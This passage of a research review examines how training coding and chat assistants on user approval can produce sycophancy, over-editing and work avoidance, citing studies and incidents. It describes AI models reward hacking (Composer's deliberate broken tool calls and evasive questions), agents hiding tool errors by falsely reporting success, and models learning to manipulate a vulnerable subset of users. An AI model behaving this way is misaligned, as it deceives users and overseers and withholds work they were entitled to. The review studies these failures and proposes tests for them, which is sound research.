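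Sun and colleagues also asked three of the agents to review their own flawed C and C++ code. They identified the flaw in about 70% of cases. When asked instead why they had written the code that way, they cited similar flawed code elsewhere in the project about 77% of the time. But the five agents rarely warned the user without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 did so most often, at a rate of 11.8%, and three agents never did.

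These answers do not prove that the agents knew about the flaws while writing the code. The agents may have found the flaws only when asked to review the code, and their explanations of their own behaviour may be wrong.

### Building on a mistaken assumption

*Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a developer misdiagnoses a bug. Five models each tried to repair the same 538 faulty Python programs under three conditions: with a correct diagnosis, with a confident diagnosis that blamed the wrong part of the code, and with no diagnosis. The wrong diagnosis produced the fewest working repairs. The three open-weight models did worse with it than with no diagnosis, while GPT-5.3 Codex resisted it best.

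When the researchers separately asked the models whether the wrong diagnoses were correct, the models mostly said no. Jaiswal and colleagues concluded that models recognise a bad instruction and follow it anyway. Their test is weaker evidence than it appears because it included only wrong diagnoses, so a model that called every diagnosis incorrect would have got a perfect score. The models also used little or no step-by-step reasoning in the main experiment.

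Showing models failing tests did not help much. In a follow-up, the researchers took programs that a wrong diagnosis had already made worse and gave models up to five more wrong instructions, each with a failing test. Models were no more likely to deviate from the instructions in the fifth round than in the first.

Assistants may also go along with false claims about code quality. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (Fahad, Asif and Tawhid, 2026) tested two open-source models on finding code smells, which are signs of poor design such as an overlong function. Telling the models that the code was clean changed up to 72% of their verdicts. But the prompts also told the models to give a rating of "none", so a model could change its verdict by following that instruction without accepting the claim. Asking for evidence from the code before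 the verdict and labelling the claim as unverified reduced the share of changed verdicts to as low as 12%.

Changing an answer can be the right response to a challenge, because the developer may be right. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) recommends reporting both how often a model corrects a wrong answer after a challenge and how often it gives up a correct one. An assistant that ignored everything developers said would never yield to a false claim, but it would also never fix the mistakes they pointed out.

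The effect on developers can be large, at least for beginners. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 undergraduates debugged two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. In one program, for example, the training data had ten times as many examples of one group as of the other. The students had 10 to 15 minutes per program and used a different chatbot for each. The researchers varied the order and which chatbot went with which program.

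Both chatbots used GPT-4.1 and received a list of the student's apparent misconceptions from another model that had access to the solutions. The researchers instructed one chatbot to agree with the student. The other had no such instruction and usually corrected the misconceptions. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases, and calculated how much of the possible improvement each student achieved.

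Students achieved an average of 49% of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the more sycophantic one. The 5% gain was not significantly different from no improvement. Students asked the two chatbots similar numbers of questions containing misconceptions and relied on them about equally often, but they spent much more of their time following bad advice with the more sycophantic one.

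Seventeen of the 24 students did not notice that one chatbot was more agreeable than the other. They rated the two about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, but thought their programs had improved more with the less sycophantic one. If developers respond like these students, their ratings will do little to stop an assistant from agreeing with their mistakes.

One student's session shows how feedback could make this worse. The student believed the model was not overfitting, or learning its training examples too closely to work well on new ones. The less sycophantic chatbot said it was overfitting and suggested a fix. The student ignored the fix and later rated the chatbot low for reliability, still convinced the chatbot was wrong. A company training on that rating would have penalised correct advice.

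Bo and colleagues used instructions to create the sycophancy, so their experiment measures its effects but doesn't test whether training causes it. The difference between ordinary assistants would probably be smaller than in the experiment, because the less sycophantic chatbot had hints derived from the solutions. Experienced developers would also start with fewer misconceptions.

### Carrying out a request that should be questioned

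Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. It has no natural end, so an assistant has to judge when further changes are not worthwhile. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) tested that judgment in two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, running five models between them. They used 60 Java codebases they considered clean: 50 short textbook algorithms and ten highly graded student projects.

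Another language model played the developer and asked for more refactoring ten times in a row. It could not say what to change, where or why. The agent left the code alone in only 454 of the 3,000 resulting turns.

Standard measures of complexity, poor design and maintenance effort fell sharply in the first turn, then levelled off. The codebases were therefore not quite as clean as the researchers had assumed, and a first round of edits was reasonable. The later rounds are harder to defend because they improved the code little and made parts of it more dependent on each other.

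Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues defined six measures of excessive compliance. Two of them count the lines an agent added, deleted or edited, divided by the number of lines in the original code. One covers the turns before the agent first leaves the code unchanged, and the other covers the turns after that. The results for four of the models on the short algorithms were:

| Model | Changes before first stop | Changes after first stop |
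|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.4 times the original code | 6.7 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.2 times | 1.4 times |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.5 times | 0.4 times |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.0 times | none |

GPT-5.4 never stopped before the tenth turn, so it made no changes after stopping. Claude Opus 4.8 stopped earliest, after about three turns on average, but made the most changes when the requests continued. On the larger student projects, the changes before the first stop came to between 0.5 and 0.9 times the original code.

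A third measure is how often an agent that said no more changes were needed had edited the code in the same turn. For Claude Opus 4.8 this was 24% on the algorithms and 72% on the student projects. These figures are less reliable, because the researchers identified the statements by searching for key phrases. The search flagged about 600 turns in total, and the agent had edited the code in roughly 170 of them. Some of those will be real contradictions, but the search could also have flagged an agent that tidied one function and said the rest was already clean.

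The researchers made the simulated developer demanding, as a "semi-adversarial" worst case, so the results do not show how often agents over-edit in ordinary work. But the pattern held when the phrasing changed. Agents made even more changes before stopping when the simulated developer gave specific directions, as an expert would. They also kept editing large open-source projects, although the changes were smaller relative to the amount of code.

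Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the models' existing tendencies, but they did not test what caused it or compare versions of a model from before and after any kind of training. They also did not check whether the code still worked after all the changes.

The refactoring results could reflect a general readiness to edit code rather than deference to the developer. Rewarding acceptance might encourage that readiness, but other training could also produce it. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of ordinary coding tasks, agents made unintended changes to the body of the code in up to 59% of cases, without anyone pressing them to do more. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examines 20,574 real sessions and reports that agents broke an explicit instruction from the developer in 38% of the episodes where agent and developer were at odds. Agents that mainly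 deferred to developers would break such instructions less often.

### What else could make an assistant conform?

Imitation learned in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text and code, explains much of the copying. Existing projects tend to be consistent, so a model that predicts code well will predict more of what it has just been shown. It may also reproduce old mistakes it memorised in training. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) had seven models complete lines that had once contained bugs in public Java projects. The models were given only the code before the bug, but on average 44% of their wrong completions were identical to the historical mistake. Either the models had memorised the faulty line or it was an easy mistake to make.

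Training to follow instructions is a stronger candidate for the other two kinds of conformity, because its examples usually assume that the request makes sense. *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that most models depended on an explicit prompt to catch false premises in coding requests. In the refactoring experiment, an agent that kept editing was also doing what the developer had asked, and none of the prompt styles tested gave it permission to leave the code alone. If agents stopped promptly once they had that permission, obedience would explain the result better than approval-seeking.

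General RLHF could contribute too. *Not One Belief* (2026) summarises work that traced sycophancy in chat assistants partly to human ratings that reward agreement. But Yang, Zehr and colleagues (*Don't Blame The Preferences*, 2026) found that much of the sycophancy appears earlier in training. They tested three small open models after each training stage, using benchmarks that measured whether a model echoed users' opinions, gave up correct answers under pressure, or flattered people who asked for advice.

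Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest later increase came from a different stage, reinforcement learning in which a program checked the model's answers. One model's rate of agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% after this stage, so rewarding correct answers does not necessarily make a model less agreeable.

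This weakens the assumption that sycophancy must come from feedback, but it does not rule out acceptance training as a cause. The three models learned from fixed collections of preferred and rejected answers, mostly for general chat. Someone comparing two such answers may not share the belief expressed in the prompt, whereas a developer deciding whether to accept a suggestion judges it by their own beliefs, including mistaken ones.

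An agent may also go along with a mistake because it has not noticed it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that coding agents asked whether an implementation was correct were right only 53% of the time. That is well below the 70% in the security experiment, where the agents reviewed only code that contained a flaw. Better checking would help agents catch mistakes they overlook, but it would not stop them from repeating mistakes they already recognise.

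These causes can all operate alongside acceptance training. If a model already often goes along with the developer, acceptance training has many such suggestions to reinforce. No public experiment appears to have measured whether it reinforces them, so this drift has been argued for but not demonstrated.

### How to isolate the effect of acceptance

Researchers could start with three copies of one trained model. One copy would learn from developers' accepts and rejects, and another from thorough tests of the same kinds of task. The third would learn from accepts and rejects shuffled at random among the suggestions, to show what additional training does when the feedback carries no information. All the copies would need the same amount of training and, ideally, would end up equally far from the original model.

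The researchers would then give every copy the same new tasks in three forms: with a correct diagnosis from the developer, with a wrong one, and with none. The harm from a wrong diagnosis is:

H = success rate with no diagnosis − success rate with a wrong diagnosis

If H were larger for the copy trained on acceptance than for the copies trained on tests and on shuffled feedback, training on acceptance would be the likely cause. The tasks where the developer's diagnosis is correct would show whether the model had become more credulous or had just learned to make better use of what developers say. The same comparison would work for secure and insecure surrounding code, and for requests to refactor code that does and doesn't need it.

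Training on acceptance can teach an assistant to agree with developers' mistaken beliefs only if the developers giving the feedback hold some. Before training anything, a company could easily check its existing logs for a bias toward agreement. It would find sessions in which later tests proved the developer's diagnosis wrong, then compare how often developers accepted suggestions that followed the diagnosis with how often they accepted suggestions that contradicted it. If the two rates were equal, training on acceptance would do little to teach the model to agree with developers.

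## Do assistants learn to hold back?

Training on developers' responses has made a deployed code assistant hold back at least twice. Jackson and colleagues described both cases in their account of the live training of Composer, the model behind Cursor's coding agent. Each time, the reward penalized Composer for work that went badly but not for avoiding work.

### Broken tool calls

A coding agent acts through tool calls, which are structured messages that tell the surrounding software to do things such as read a file or run a command. If a message has the wrong format, the software can't carry it out. Cursor originally discarded these cases from its training data, understandably, since a malformed message looks like a technical fault and contains no work to judge. But Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

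In the policy gradient formula, discarding an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. If Composer has a 20% chance of succeeding at a task, trying earns −0.6 on average, so a broken call is better because it earns 0. If the chance is 80%, trying earns 0.6 on average and is the better choice. Composer therefore has an incentive to make broken calls only on tasks it would fail more often than not, which probably include many where developers most need help.

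Like Tab's choice to show nothing, broken calls could become more common without ever earning a positive reward, because each failure made Composer less likely to attempt similar tasks in the ordinary way. Jackson and colleagues describe the calls as deliberate, but training could produce them without the model planning them.

Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken tool calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, trying can never have a lower expected reward than making a broken call. Cursor has not published how it noticed the behaviour or how common it was. The short hints it later added to Composer 2.5's training can also correct mistaken tool calls, according to *Cursor's Composer 2.5 Brings Smarter, More Reliable AI Coding Agents*.

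### Questions instead of edits

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid having a bad edit lower its reward by not writing the code at all. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the developer clarifying questions.

Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous and to avoid editing too eagerly, so some shift from editing to asking was welcome. With a sound reward, the shift would stop once the extra questions did more harm than the edits they replaced. Jackson and colleagues wrote that, because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to edit less never reversed, and that the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not stepped in.

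They did not describe the quirk. One reward that would behave this way scores each edit against the average edit and gives every question a score of 0. Edits that are riskier than average then score below 0, so the model replaces them with questions. That makes the average edit safer, which pushes some of the remaining edits below average, and the model drops those too. This would continue until only the safest edits were left.

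Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilized the behaviour. Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to go unnoticed in live training than in a simulation, because real users want their work done and each hack becomes a kind of bug report. Cursor did find both of these hacks, but a drop in editing is easy to count, unlike mistakes that developers overlook.

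The two cases are clear evidence that live training can teach a deployed assistant to avoid work. They are weaker evidence against using acceptance as a measure, because both faults came from how Cursor converted events into rewards and could have occurred even if developers had judged all the code correctly.

### Fewer suggestions, about as many accepted

Developers are less likely to notice when an inline assistant holds back, because they never see what it would have suggested. The Tab model that Cursor released in September 2025 had a 28% higher acceptance rate than its predecessor, and Jain reported that it also made 21% fewer suggestions. If both figures are relative changes and both models had the same number of opportunities, the number of accepted suggestions changed by a factor of:

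0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01

Developers therefore accepted only about 1% more suggestions than before. The number they rejected changed more. Cursor did not publish the starting acceptance rate, so the table uses 30% as an example.

| Hypothetical case | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 790 |
| Accepted | 300 | 303 |
| Rejected | 700 | 487 |

With the rewards from Cursor's simplified example, the total reward would more than double, from 50 to 106, almost entirely because there were 213 fewer rejections. The totals also don't show whether developers accepted the same kinds of suggestion as before. The new model could have replaced some difficult but valuable suggestions with an equal number of easy ones.

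In 2025, GitHub published similar figures for its next edit suggestions, comparing each new model with the one then in use. The last column below is the product of the two changes, under the same assumptions.

| Release | Shown rate | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +29.7% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0.0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4.5% |

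In April, GitHub showed more suggestions and developers accepted a larger share of them, as expected from a better model. The May and November releases together raised the acceptance rate by 56%, but developers accepted about 4.5% fewer suggestions. GitHub did not publish margins of error, so the small fall in November could be due to chance.

GitHub deliberately made the feature show fewer suggestions after developers complained that it showed too many. The company added training examples in which the right response was to do nothing, and it adjusted the thresholds for showing an edit. The rate at which developers hid suggestions fell by 20.0% in May and 25.6% in November, which suggests that many of them preferred models that made fewer suggestions. Others had asked for an assistant that makes suggestions immediately and keeps making them. GitHub concluded that no single setting suits everyone,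 and it was exploring a version that would adapt to how often each developer accepts, dismisses or ignores suggestions.

### When should a filter hide a suggestion?

A company can also hold suggestions back with a display filter. Mozannar and colleagues worked out when this would save a programmer time. Their formula for the time a suggestion saves implies that the assistant should show it only if the chance of acceptance is above:

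p* = (time to check it + time spent waiting) / (time to write the code − time to edit the suggestion)

Suppose a simple line takes 10 seconds to write by hand, and a suggestion for it takes 2.5 seconds to wait for and check and needs no editing. The threshold p* is then 25%. If a difficult block takes 120 seconds to write by hand, and its suggestion takes 10 seconds to wait for and check and 20 seconds to edit, p* is 10%. Showing that suggestion would save the programmer five seconds on average if it had a 15% chance of acceptance, but a filter with a fixed threshold of 25% would hide it. To avoid hiding suggestions that save time on average, a fixed threshold must be no higher than the lowest p* of any suggestion.

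The formula counts errors only through the time spent editing, so it leaves out bugs that nobody notices. Mozannar and colleagues could not calculate p* in practice because their best model explained only 13% of the variation in checking time. They built their filter on the predicted chance of acceptance instead.

The filter has two stages. Before Copilot generates anything, the first model looks at the code and the programmer's recent behaviour. A programmer who has rejected the last 30 suggestions, for example, will probably reject the next one. If the first model is confident, it decides alone, which saves the computation needed to generate a suggestion. Otherwise Copilot writes the suggestion, and a second model, which can also use the suggested code, decides whether to show it. The researchers choose how sure the filter must be that programmers would have rejected what it hides.

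Mozannar and colleagues tested the filter on past Copilot logs. A cautious setting hid 25.3% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. A more aggressive setting hid 52.9%, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%. The researchers calculated that the aggressive setting would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, though they expected this to be an overestimate.

The calculation contains a mistake. Out of 1,000 suggestions, programmers accepted 225. The filter would hide 529, including 46 that programmers had accepted (8.7% of 529). That leaves 179 accepted suggestions out of 471, an acceptance rate of 38%. The published formula subtracts 4.6% of the 225 accepted suggestions, when it should subtract 4.6% of all 1,000, so it removes about 10 accepted suggestions instead of 46. The same mistake affects the cautious setting, where the reported gain of 7.2 percentage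 points should be 5.8.

The aggressive filter would therefore lose about a fifth of all accepted suggestions, but it would spare programmers 483 rejections, roughly ten for each acceptance lost. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much time an accepted suggestion saves and a rejected one wastes, which the logs don't record. Mozannar and colleagues cited Goodhart's law as a reason not to rely on acceptance rate here, and said only a user study could establish whether the filter makes programmers more productive.

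GitHub has used a simpler filter in Copilot. GitHub (2023) reported that the filter reduced unwanted suggestions by 4.5%. Mozannar and colleagues describe it as a minimal version of their method, which they had presented to GitHub.

JetBrains, which makes programming editors, raised its code assistant's acceptance rate without retraining the model that writes the code, as its *AI Code Completion* (2025) describes. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* reports later A/B tests in which filters raised the acceptance rate by 33% for Python, 47% for Java and 48% for Kotlin. The share of all code that came from completions fell by 14%, 10% and 14%. None of these falls was statistically significant, but each test had fewer than 300 users, and the share fell in all three. A larger test, with about 3,500 users, examined a model that decides whether to request a suggestion. The acceptance rate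 rose by 2.7% and the share of code from completions fell by 2.4%, and both changes were statistically significant.

Some filters do not consider the suggested code. The filter in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) uses only records of editor activity from before the assistant calls the model. It may predict well whether a developer is receptive to a suggestion, but it can't favour correct code over wrong code.

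Withholding a suggestion also hides whether that was a mistake, because developers can't accept a suggestion they never see. JetBrains has to turn its filters off to collect unbiased data for training new ones, which makes the product noticeably worse for the users involved. Cursor's training has a similar weakness. In Jain's simplified reward, showing nothing earns 0 whether or not the developer would have welcomed a suggestion. If Tab almost never makes suggestions in some situation, there is little data to show that developers would now accept one.

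### The case for restraint

Interruptions take attention, but the delay they cause can be small. *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete* (Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard, 2024) measured this delay as nine people typed 42 set sentences with and without next-word suggestions. A correct suggestion delayed their next keystroke by about 9 milliseconds and a wrong one by about 50. In a simulation using these delays, the fastest policy was to show the top suggestion every time, however unlikely it was to be right.

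Chitnis and colleagues point out that real users do not like constant suggestions, so something other than typing speed must matter to them. Code also takes far longer to check than a single word. Copilot users typically spent several seconds on each suggestion, including the checks they made after accepting it. A developer holding a complicated plan in mind may also lose track of it, and repeated bad suggestions may lead developers to ignore good ones.

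*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examines 7,660 successful attempts at coding tasks and reports that, on average, about 11% of the units of code in an agent's changes were unnecessary. Most of this extra code changed how the program behaved, so it gave developers more to review and more that could go wrong. But on one of the two benchmarks, 11 of the 18 models left less unnecessary code than human developers did.

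### Caution that comes from the training data

GitHub's first next-edit model, which learned from pull requests, was already too cautious before the company used any reinforcement learning. It often suggested nothing, and it tended not to edit unfinished code or the line a developer was typing. GitHub found that it performed worse than a language model without the special training.

GitHub blamed the pull requests it had used as training data. They contain the finished changes but not the order in which developers made them, and they leave out half-written lines and abandoned edits. A model trained on them has seen little of the messy code developers have on screen as they work, which could explain its reluctance. But GitHub also noted that pull requests contain almost no examples in which the right response is to leave the code alone, which should have made the model less reluctant.

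A shortage of examples of holding back did make a later model too eager. *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) describes the Copilot team's model for predicting where in a file the developer will edit next. Its training data had far fewer examples of staying on the current line than of jumping elsewhere, and staff who tried it found the frequent jumps distracting. Adding more examples of staying put made the model more accurate both when it should stay and when it should jump.

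The fact that an assistant holds back is therefore poor evidence of the effect of its reward. To show that acceptance training was the cause, a company would have to compare the same model before and after that training, as Cursor could when it tracked changes in how often Composer made edits.

### Telling restraint from evasion

The number of suggestions shown is a useful first measure if a company also looks at how much code developers keep. GitHub tracks both for its inline completions. If an assistant shows fewer suggestions but developers keep as much code as before, the assistant has probably dropped suggestions they did not need. If developers also keep less code, some of the missing suggestions were useful.

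A developer's next action can show whether the assistant was wrong to stay silent, and Duvvur and colleagues used this in training. Their first public test had increased the amount of code written with next edit suggestions by 23%, but developers rejected distant suggestions more often than nearby ones. The team then added RL with a reward based on how closely the predicted location matched where the developer's cursor later went, with unnecessary jumps penalized. The resulting model increased the amount of code written with the feature and lowered the rejection rate, which is better evidence of useful restraint than a higher acceptance rate alone. Unlike a reward that gives every silence 0, this method can also count staying put as an error when the developer went on to edit somewhere else.

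Questions from an agent are harder to judge. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asked questions more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks. A careful agent might do this because difficult requests leave out more details, but an evasive agent would also do it because it is more likely to fail. Tasks that are difficult but completely specified would distinguish between these explanations, since a careful agent would have little to ask about them.

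In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed details from software bug reports and let a model ask about them before a coding agent started work. They trained a small model to ask varied questions about missing information that the user could provide and that was likely to affect success.

| Information given to the agent | Average number of questions | Tasks solved |
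|---|---|---|
| Incomplete report, no questions | 0 | 22.4% |
| Answers to GPT-5's questions | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| Answers to the trained model's questions | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Complete report | 0 | 41.6% |

When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left out the reward for questions that users could answer, the agent solved only 24.4% of tasks, hardly more than with no questions. A language model with access to the full report simulated the user, so the experiment does not measure real developers' patience. *CONTRA* (2026) uses the stricter test of whether the answer to a question would change what the program does. If every plausible answer would lead to the same edit, asking only delays that edit.

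A company could apply that test to Composer by replaying sessions in which it asked a question. One copy of the model would receive the developer's answer, and another would make the edit without it. If their edits passed the same thorough tests equally often, the answer had not helped. If both copies usually failed, Composer probably could not do the task, and saying so would have been more useful to the developer than asking a question.

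Any such test needs cases where the assistant should act as well as cases where it should not, because excessive caution looks like an improvement if only the latter are tested. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), agents given code that had already been fixed made unnecessary edits in 35% to 65% of cases. Telling them to check whether the problem still existed, and to leave the code alone if it did not, raised the share of correct decisions not to edit to 80.5% for one agent and 88.5% for another. But in a further test on code that was still wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made an edit in only 18.7% of cases when given the same instruction, and GPT-5.4 mini in only 6.4%.

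## What happened when chat models were trained on thumbs-up, and does it carry over to code?

The best-documented case of a product drifting after training on users' approval is a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that OpenAI released in April 2025. It flattered users and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Its training had included a reward for thumbs-up ratings, which resemble the accepts and rejects that Cursor uses to train Tab.

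### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained and tested the April update. OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with RL on several rewards at once, for things like correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

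OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that this probably amplified the shift.

A moderate change in the balance of rewards can be enough to reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.2 higher than a flattering one on the primary reward but 0.3 lower on users' ratings. If the primary reward has weight w and the ratings have weight 1 − w, the honest answer earns more only when:

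0.2w > 0.3(1 − w), or w > 0.6

OpenAI has not published its reward weights, so this example uses invented ones. Training favours honesty when the primary reward has 70% of the weight, but flattery when it has 50%.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which do not involve users, generally looked good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that after the offline tests, OpenAI tried a handful of candidate models on some of its users in A/B tests, and that one version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

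Staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it felt off. They set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy, according to three employees. OpenAI's milder account is that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so it had only the testers' impressions to weigh against good results from users, and it decided to launch.

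The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also acknowledged more serious problems, such as fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

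OpenAI called its explanation of the cause an early assessment and said that each of the changes "may have played a part". Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more firmly that OpenAI's teams found they had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

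The reward for ratings may not have caused the sycophancy. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a model that had all the other changes but no reward for ratings. The late-March version it went back to was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. If the reward for ratings was new in April, it can't explain the March version. But OpenAI said in its first statement that it normally uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape its models, so it is unclear how much of the April reward was new.

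User approval influenced the update twice, first as a reward and then as a reason to choose HH over other candidates, so the A/B test was not an independent check on the reward. The same problem can arise with code assistants. If a company trains a model on acceptance and then uses acceptance rates to decide whether to release it, a model that has learned to win acceptance without being more useful will do well in both training and the release test.

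### Rewarding hearts

Experiments at Meta give clearer evidence of cause, because the company trained models that differed only in how much weight their training gave to user approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes the method. Users of Meta's chatbot can add a heart, called a "love" reaction, to a message, and do so for about one message in a thousand. Meta trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get a heart.

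It then trained three versions of a chat model. All three had rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), but they differed in the weight on predicted love reactions, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In an A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Measure | No weight | Moderate (0.1) | Heavy (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions, compared with no weight | – | +9.7% | +28% |
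| Helpfulness score, compared with no weight | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores come from a separate reward model trained on annotators' judgments, so they don't directly measure how much help users lost. But the scores fell as love reactions rose, even though helpfulness was still part of the reward.

The model learned to end conversations early because people often add a heart when a conversation ends. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as an average message to receive one. Both versions trained on love reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them, and one response to a user's greeting was that it had been nice chatting.

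The goodbyes were easy to spot, but they probably account for little of the rise in love reactions. Per 100,000 messages, the heavily trained model wrote about 2,100 more containing "bye" and received 28 more love reactions. If a goodbye doubled a message's chance of a love reaction, as it usually does, the extra goodbyes would explain only about two of the 28. Most of the others probably came from the model's more cheerful tone, which Meta also noticed, so a company could remove the goodbyes and still have most of the drift.

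Meta later decided against using predictions of thumbs-up ratings as a direct reward in live RL for the AI characters on its social apps. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, give several reasons:

- Users often gave no rating to an early clarifying question but rated the final answer, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions.
- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.
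- Ratings were more positive for some kinds of conversation than others, so a reward model could do well by recognising the kind of conversation instead of judging the answer.
- The reward model paid too much attention to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier.

Meta still used the predictions to help choose which answers to train on, a weaker form of optimization. It had also seen one version of its model overfit a learned reward. In users' conversations, a reward model preferred that version to the previous one 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range of 50% to 65%. On internal conversations the figure was only 43.7%. When Meta tested the version on the public, a measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9%.

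In both Meta reports, training on user approval discouraged questions, whereas Composer learned to ask too many. A model rewarded mainly for thumbs-ups misses a chance at reward when it asks a question that receives no rating. Composer could lose reward for a bad edit, and it could avoid that loss by asking a question instead. Whether a code assistant trained on approval asks too little or too much therefore depends on how its maker scores a question relative to the alternatives, and the chat results alone aren't enough to predict which.

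### Learning which users to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how harmful this kind of training could become. Language models played the users and rated the chat model's answers. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chat model to imitate the highest-rated ones and avoid the lowest-rated ones, then repeated the process with the new model. Most experiments used Llama 3 8B, a small and now old model that had already had safety training and rarely behaved badly at the start.

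One of the study's four settings resembles a coding agent's work. A user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. A coding agent that receives an error from a test or deployment tool may have the same choice between reporting the error and hiding it.

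In another setting, users described a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs, and some gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It distinguished the two groups using background information in the conversation, which originally implied that the 2% were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The effect remained when the researchers replaced those hints with other differences between the groups.

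Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. First, they mixed ordinary safety training data into each round. Even when this made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's results on standard safety tests. A company that relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

They then used another language model, GPT-4o mini, to find and remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, and none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. But with the booking chatbot, filtering led the model to stop falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, which users would eventually discover, and to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

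Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed much of the harm, because their general questions don't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. Scores often changed little after training, and when only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers, the scores matched the original model's.

We can't tell from the experiment how often real users would reward such answers, because the researchers instructed the simulated users to do so. They acknowledged that the feedback in one setting was unrealistic. Similar behaviour appeared in larger models, with up to 27 billion weights. The results are good evidence that a model can find and exploit a small group of unreliable raters, but not that any company's users have taught a model to do this.

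### Do real users prefer agreement?

The main evidence comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

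People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. They also rated its answers as better, by 9% on average in the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). A company that trained on those ratings would be rewarding answers that had made people's judgment worse.

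People still seem to prefer sycophantic chatbots after trying the alternatives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful.

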